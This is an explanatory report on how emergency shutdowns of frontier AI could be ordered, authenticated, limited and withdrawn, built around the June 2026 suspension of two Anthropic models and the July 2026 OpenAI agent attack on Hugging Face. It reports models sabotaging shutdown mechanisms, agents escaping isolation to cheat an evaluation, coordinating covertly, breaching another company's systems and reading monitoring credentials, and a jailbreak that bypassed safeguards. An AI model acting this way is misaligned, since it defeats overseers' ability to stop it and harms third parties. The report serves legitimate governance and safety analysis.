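# Emergency shutdown of frontier AI: how it could be ordered, authenticated, limited and withdrawn

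## What can be shut down, and what makes an order trustworthy

In an emergency shutdown of frontier AI, someone suddenly stops or restricts one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or the computers that run it, because they judge that leaving it on is too dangerous. A government might order the shutdown, the company that built the model might decide on it alone, or the owner of a data centre might cut off a tenant. Until 2026 such shutdowns were mainly theoretical. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreigners' access to two of them. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would write shutdown duties into law.

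News coverage usually calls the mechanism a "kill switch". Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that this phrase describes a device, while the hard part is the institution that determines who may stop what, on what evidence, and who is accountable if the stop comes too late or should never have happened. Here, a shutdown order is an instruction to stop or restrict a model, service, training run or facility. The shutdown channel is the people, messages, keys and equipment that carry the order.

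### From training run to customer

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Training uses thousands of accelerators (chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs) for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, so a halted run can usually resume from the last saved copy.

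Running the finished model is called inference. Each copy needs far fewer chips than training did, and developers load copies onto servers in many data centres. Some of these data centres belong to the developer, but many belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing. Customers rarely have access to the weights. Their software sends a request over the internet through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receives an answer. Each request carries a credential that identifies the account.

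*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates four roles in this chain: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who serves it, the user who sends requests, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. These are often different companies, and an order addressed to one does not by itself affect the other three.

More and more of the customer's software consists of agents, programs that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The model still only produces text. Perez explains that when a model "sends an email", it outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the message. People can therefore stop an agent by conventional means, such as revoking that program's credentials, whatever the model outputs.

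### Where a stop can act

| Point | What stops | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One customer's access, or a single agent or session | Developer or cloud provider; often the customer too | The customer's own products |
| Model service | A model, for everyone the service reaches | Developer; cloud provider for the copies it hosts | Every product built on that model |
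| Training run | The making of a new model | Developer | Little outside the company; work since the last saved copy |
| Facility | All computing in one data centre | The building's operator | Other tenants' work |
| Network | Traffic in and out | Operator and telecoms carriers | Other tenants' traffic, and perhaps the shutdown channel itself |
| Power | Everything electrical | Utility for the grid supply, operator for the backup | Cooling, and any neighbours on the same line |
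| Chip | Accelerators with a built-in lock | Whoever holds the authorising keys | All other work on those chips |

A stop at the facility, the network or the power supply can work without the developer's help where someone else runs the building, but it also affects tenants who have nothing to do with the model. A stop at the account, the model service or the training run is narrower, but the authority mostly needs the developer to carry it out. Tools for stopping single accounts and agents are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Even at this level, it can be unclear who is responsible. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* gives the example of AI embedded in business software, where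 either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the authority to shut it down. The chip lock, at the bottom of the table, is still a proposal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware-enabled controls its lowest readiness grade, which is for ideas without a working prototype. Today's leading accelerators handle both training and inference, so a lock on them would stop both. Researchers interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* want manufacturers to switch to chips that are practical only for inference, which would let governments block new training while existing models keep running.

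Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping one building "could be trivially easy" by cutting the power or the internet connection. A popular model is harder to stop because it runs as many copies in many buildings, and The Indian Express (2026) points out that data centres have backup systems meant to keep work going through an outage. In Perez's analysis, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it. Even after an agent is halted, tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent may still be carried out.

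Agents can change models, too. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted alongside Vermeer, says that the program around the model (the "harness") can be 20 or 30 lines of code, and that when one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can call another's. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong, because it assumes that some capable model will stay available, and every such model needs chips that someone owns and someone powers. But his example does show that if one company shuts down its model, however quickly, the agent may just switch to a competitor's.

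### Copied and released weights

Everything at the top of the table depends on the developer keeping the weights to itself. Some developers publish theirs ("open weights"), and a thief could copy the rest. Anyone with a copy can run the model without an account or API, so the developer cannot shut that copy down. Safeguards trained into the model do not reliably survive either. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, although controls on an outside platform can persist.

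*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running a model at scale still takes specialised computing that most people cannot afford and that usually sits in central clusters. An authority could still find those clusters after the weights are released. The same paper warns that a true peer-to-peer network, with the work spread over many participants' machines, might leave no obvious point of intervention. Compression also makes intervention harder, because it fits capabilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers from any monitoring regime, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. How much a facility-level stop can achieve therefore depends on how good the freely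 available models are at the time, which changes every few months.

### Three situations

Misuse by a customer is the most familiar case. The model works as designed, but a person uses it for fraud or to attack a computer network, for example. Closing the account is usually the proportionate response and does not affect other customers, but the culprit can open another account or go elsewhere.

Loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, is different in kind. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides such incidents into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. For the impossible ones, he proposes resilience, meaning investment beforehand that leaves an AI less to attack. A shutdown order applies to the costly ones, and it has to allow for a system that works against it. Perez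 reviews over 100,000 trials on thirteen models in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. A benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios put resistance at about 16%. The higher figure comes from contrived dilemmas, and nobody has a real-world rate. Still, either rate is high enough to rule out a shutdown method that depends on the model's cooperation, and Perez therefore wants controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass.

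Sometimes people find a danger before any harm occurs, as when a tester shows that users can bypass a model's safeguards. The June 2026 suspension was a case of this kind. People may have time to debate the danger, and they will have much to debate because no one has been harmed and the evidence is a demonstration. If the model is still in training, the developer can halt the run and secure the weights. Once a dangerous model exists, as Barnett and colleagues observe, governments have to concentrate on inference, and a ban on further training matters less.

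### Failed and false shutdowns

A shutdown channel can go wrong in two opposite ways. A failed shutdown occurs when nobody carries out a justified order in time. A false shutdown results from a forged, mistaken or abusive order, or from a fault in the channel.

Perez illustrates the pair with the red button beside an escalator. Washington's transit authority at first left its buttons unpublicised, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. In February 2026, riders in the Boston area passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing a marked button, and he died ten days later. The local transit authority then ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone used the stop within about two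 minutes. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked. Publicising a button may help people use it in an emergency, but it also makes the button easier to abuse.

The same trade-off applies to AI. If one duty officer can stop a model with a phone call, a justified order arrives in minutes, but so does an order from anyone who can imitate the officer. A law that requires several approvals and a written finding makes imitation much harder, but a real emergency may be over before the last approval arrives. Readiness to obey is not good in itself, and Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger posing as its owner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists the security of the off-switch among its open problems and says that human hackers could abuse it, as could a misaligned AI that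 shuts off other AI activities.

A false shutdown would be expensive. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows built on a model could break overnight if someone triggers the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. As for failure to stop, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and no stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. That figure is not a rate of failed shutdowns, because it includes harms that nobody could have stopped. Where a stop was possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means in cases involving vehicles and robots.

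### One order, five questions

Suppose that at two in the morning a duty officer at a commerce ministry orders a data-centre operator to stop serving one named model from one site for 24 hours. The night manager there has never met the officer. Before acting, she needs to know who sent the order, whether anyone altered it, whether it is current, what it covers and when it ends.

The manager can learn little about the sender from a letterhead or a familiar voice, but she can learn more from a digital signature. The ministry keeps a secret number, its private key, and hands out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the text of the order to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the order. Making a valid signature without the private key is not feasible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry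 for *digital signature* lists authentication of origin, integrity and non-repudiation as the services a signature provides. Chen, Moody and colleagues explain in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that non-repudiation gives third parties evidence of who signed, since the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. The manager may need that evidence if her tenant sues.

To check the signature, she must already have the ministry's public key from a source she trusts. Even a valid signature does not prove that the officer had the legal power to give the order, or that nobody had stolen the key. A quorum signature reduces the risk from a stolen key by requiring at least *k* of *n* key holders to sign. If three of five must sign, a forger needs three keys, but three holders who are asleep, missing or under pressure can block a genuine order. Forging an order takes *k* keys and blocking one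 takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so if *n* is fixed, requiring one more key to forge an order means that one fewer holder is needed to block it. Adding holders raises the total, but it also means more people to vet and to wake.

Alteration is simpler to detect. If someone changes "this site" to "all sites" in a signed order, the signature check fails. The signature protects only the signed text, so it can't be used to verify a later phone call that widens the order.

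In a replay attack, an attacker re-sends a genuine old order, and its signature will still be valid. A replayed stop order could shut the model down again, and a replayed order to resume service could do more harm by restarting the model during a real emergency. A date and serial number on each order help the operator detect replays, provided it keeps a log and a reliable clock. Alternatively, the operator's equipment can generate a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the ministry must include in the message it signs. An old message will not contain the new number, but this method requires a working connection in both directions.

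Scope may be the manager's hardest question, because she may not know which of her tenants' machines run the named model. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a cloud provider's records already show chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network use. In cooperative settings, classifiers working from such data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but identifying one particular model is much harder. Attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about what it is and what software it runs, could help the manager match the order to particular machines. The ministry could also use it afterwards to check what those machines were running. Attestation works best when the parties are honest. Ansari's inference paper rates none of its twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that, as the deployer, subverts the attestation or lies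 about which model is running.

The order also needs a way to end. A 24-hour limit is clear, but the danger may last longer. An order that runs until the ministry withdraws it avoids that problem, but the channel must then work a second time to carry the withdrawal, and a ministry that loses its keys or is afraid to withdraw the order can leave a harmless service offline for weeks. The law gives the manager little help. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven, but no complete account of when operation may resume in any of them.

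An expiring licence lets a machine run only while it holds a recent signed permission, so the authority can stop the machine by declining to renew. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes this for accelerators because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places with no internet connection. If a licence lasts three days, a dangerous system may keep running for up to three days after the authority decides to stop it, and a network outage longer than that will stop every honest user. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite link or hand-carried storage. Losing the signing keys would be worse than a network outage because the chips would stay off permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

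## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners off both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order applied only to these two models, and the department later withdrew it in writing. The episode is therefore a fair test of whether an emergency order can be limited and revoked in practice.

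### Eighteen days or nineteen

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within hours it had disabled both models worldwide. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and 9to5Mac reported at 3:30 that afternoon that Fable 5 was available globally.

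The order lasted 18 days, the length that *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) gives for the standoff. Users were without Fable 5 for closer to 19 days, and the first partners to regain Mythos 5 had been without it for about 14. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access through those clouds as quickly as possible.

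### A licence requirement that worked as a ban

Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever located. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy of the letter that reporters saw for Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explicitly tell Anthropic to turn anything off, but the company held no such licence, so the requirement amounted to an immediate ban.

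Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses such letters to tell one company, in confidence, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS can send them without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need, and that it had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review allowed Commerce to act quickly, but it also left out the people most likely to catch a mistake.

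Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second provision lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. News accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. He named the risk of diversion to military intelligence but offered no facts to support it and did not say what the models would help such users do.

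Whether the order was lawful depends on what counts as an export. Users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, and the weights stay on the servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Commerce could reply that access amounts to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers to a huge number of questions (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

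Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer on how to build a cyberweapon might itself qualify. But that would justify controls only on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the case could have made much progress.

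These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate but complied the same evening, within hours of receiving the letter. That is encouraging for anyone worried about failed shutdowns, because the company had a very large commercial interest in the models. But it would have complied with a bad order just as readily.

### Was the danger real?

The events leading to the suspension began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

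David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its statements. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws in it.

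Anthropic later tested other models on the Amazon findings. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere after Fable 5 was taken offline. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

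On the public evidence, the order looks more like a mistake than a justified decision. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was subject to the order and had just filed for a stock-market listing. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models, but he gave no details of any findings. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

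Some people suspected that the government was abusing the export control to pursue a vendetta against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the administration. This is some evidence against a vendetta, but the request concerned a launch, and nobody made OpenAI withdraw a product that people were already using.

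### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated elsewhere. A German engineer who works in Seattle on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person unless she becomes a permanent resident. The regulations treat giving her controlled technology in Seattle as an export to Germany, and call this a "deemed export".

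Lutnick's wording applied to users' location as well as their nationality. If using a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic also needed a licence to serve an American who logged in from Munich. The company, however, described the order only in terms of foreign nationals. On the stricter reading, it could safely serve only citizens and permanent residents who were in the United States, and it would have had to verify each user's status and location.

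The records that an online service ordinarily holds are poor evidence for this:

| Record | What it suggests about place | What it suggests about nationality |
|---|---|---|
| IP address (the network address a request comes from) | Roughly where the connection joins the internet; a VPN or an office network can make that a different country | Nothing |
| Billing record | The country of the card or billing address, which may be out of date | Almost nothing; foreigners in the US have US bank cards |
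| Company account | Where the customer is registered, but not where its staff are | Whether the company itself is American, but not whether its staff are |
| Identity check | Very little; a passport holder can be anywhere | Citizenship, but a foreign citizen needs a further document to prove US permanent residence |

Only an identity check gives much evidence of nationality, and Anthropic would have needed one from every user that Friday evening. The company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Business customers were even harder to check, because a company may build Fable 5 into its internal tools and send every employee's request under one credential, so that Anthropic sees only the company. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) warns that foreign employees and contractors can reach a controlled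 model this way without logging in to it, and that autonomous agents can also pass requests along. Location checks built into chips would not have solved the problem, since they don't show who is using the chip.

The penalties also encouraged Anthropic to cut off too many people, because it risked prosecution for every foreigner it failed to block but lost only revenue and goodwill by blocking an American. Commerce could have allowed a week for compliance, or accepted written assurances from business customers about their staff. Either would probably have kept some Americans connected, but would also have left foreigners with access for longer, which is hard to accept if the danger is as grave as Sacks described.

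Cut-offs of ordinary cloud services have been much narrower. In 2025, Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union placed Nayara under sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Other customers noticed nothing in either case, because the sanctions applied to a named person or company whose account Microsoft could look up. Anthropic had no way to look up the class of people described in Lutnick's letter.

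The first relaxation of the order avoided this difficulty. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex, together with their foreign employees. Anthropic could then check a customer against a list, regardless of the nationality of the customer's staff.

Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, two weeks after barring them. Rozenshtein had warned that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) notes that those affected included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic. An order to stop a model should probably exempt, from the start, the people repairing it.

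### How Anthropic knew the letter was real

Anthropic has not said in either of its statements how it checked that the letter was genuine, and the Reuters and Bloomberg reports do not describe a check. The public evidence is mostly circumstantial. Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic that Friday, and if Sacks is right about the earlier request, the company already knew that an order might follow. Afterwards, a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and reporters obtained copies.

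A conversation with known officials is a reasonable check, and it may have been enough here, but it depends on the two sides already knowing each other. Since about late April, Anthropic had been working with several federal agencies on the approach to frontier models that the president set out in an executive order of 2 June. A smaller developer, or a data-centre operator abroad, might have had nobody to call at 5:21 on a Friday. Four House members asked Commerce when and through what channel it had first raised its concerns with the developer (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

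Outsiders had even less information, and at least one was misled about whether the suspension had ended. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm that publishes news briefs, reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks. It corrected this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), after finding no restoration on Anthropic's status page. A business that believed the first report might have switched its software back to a model that was still offline. That would have been only a nuisance, but a false report that a dangerous system had been cleared for use could cause harm.

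### What it took to end the order

Lutnick had explained how to apply for a licence but not what would make him lift the requirement. The four members of the House asked him for the criteria, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide. In practice, Anthropic and the government negotiated the conditions for lifting it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but interrupts harmless coding work more often. This dealt with the fault that had prompted the order, but Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, rapid warning of new jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick,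 in his letter of 30 June, cited a pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and an agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

Some of these measures have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to switch back on, though all of them may be sensible. An official who can suspend a product indefinitely, and who has not said what would end the suspension, can ask for a lot in return for lifting it. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

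Lutnick identified the letter of 12 June by its date, withdrew its controls and stated that neither model now needed a licence for any of the transactions he had restricted, according to the text quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He announced the withdrawal publicly, which he had not done with the original order. The end of the legal restriction did not reconnect every former user, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its wider group of domestic and international partners.

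### Customers, allies and the sovereignty objection

Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The recall did less damage than one would expect from that figure, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 by then, except those whose software switches to the newest model automatically. Losing a model that had been in service for a year would do much more damage.

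Defenders of computer networks had more reason to complain, since Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. Losing the model also set back allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

In Europe the debate was mainly about dependence on technology that others control. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* saw the episode as a warning but disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts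 that Europe could compete with Mythos or Fable, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. European companies have shown little interest in switching. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most of them still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

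*The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), disputes that the suspension was a kill switch aimed at Europe. It points out that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan, and argues that the focus on foreigners was most likely a by-product of using export law, the only tool available. This is persuasive for the first fortnight, but it does not explain why, after 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before European ones.

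The administration publicly defended the order as a response to risk. Kessler told Congress that it came from an assessment of the dangers of spreading the model, and Sacks blamed Anthropic for putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Neither argument addresses the Commission's complaint about how Washington treats its partners when it acts on such a risk. Lutnick offered allies little reassurance when he announced the approval of Fable 5. He wrote that the joint work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", in a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Kessler has also made clear that BIS could issue such an order again. He told the committee that developers who bypass the voluntary process in the June executive order now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

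## How developers stopped their own agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its agents without anyone's permission. They were running in its own research environment, on a test it had set up, and no customer depended on them. But OpenAI only began to shut them down more than eight days after they first breached another company's systems. For most of that time, it had not noticed that the agents were doing anything that called for a shutdown.

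### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

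Most of the times below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| When (UTC) | Event | Time since first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | About 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from inside Hugging Face | – |
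| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face, which has cut the agents off | 2 days 10 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own network | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 days |
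| 23 July | Staff report the research model's whole family shut down | 12 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the model and its derivatives | 14 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more copy from the same family | 18 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company spotted the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But the agents had struck on a Saturday, and by noze's daily counts, about 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed came before Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

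Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment, including every central coordinator METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. METR does not know why, and nobody else has explained it. An ordinary time limit may have helped end the attack.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later it connected its agents to the intrusion, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the public did not learn who was responsible until five days after the disclosure. That week, even a government with full legal power to shut down a model would not have known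 where to send the order. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after it received the alert. That is quick for a corporate investigation, but in that time the agents took control of a machine underlying OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents that can do this within hours might also interfere with the mechanisms meant to stop them.

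### Missed chances in May, June and July

OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have, but the people who ran incident response did not learn how significant this was. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

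On 5 July an outage led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI largely agrees. The June decision is the most instructive because the shutdown failed through judgement alone. The alarm worked, and the responders found the right run and could have ended it. Their mistake is understandable, since an agent told to hack in a hacking test will look suspicious even when nothing is wrong.

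### What OpenAI stopped and what it left running

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, cut off all outbound network access for workloads of that type. Shutting down the research model took longer. On 23 July, staff reported that its whole family was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found another copy with little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed this copy on its own computers, with no reason to hide anything. If an outside authority had asked on 24 July whether the model was off, OpenAI would probably have given a wrong answer in good faith.

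GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR estimates powered about 5% of the agents, stayed on sale. OpenAI argues that customers get a version with safeguards that the test left out. In its follow-up experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Those experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. But the distinction between the tested version and the one on sale is sensible, and customers lost nothing. OpenAI stopped one model everywhere and another only in the setting where it had misbehaved, which was a much narrower approach than the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic.

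The pauses in August were broader, though still partial. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and only for the latest models intended for release. On 26 August the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

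### Anthropic, Medicare and the September pause

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the earliest evaluations at least three months after they took place, though this delay doesn't show how long the agents ran. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In another incident, involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, months passed before anyone told the government, and a government can't consider a shutdown order for an incident it doesn't know about.

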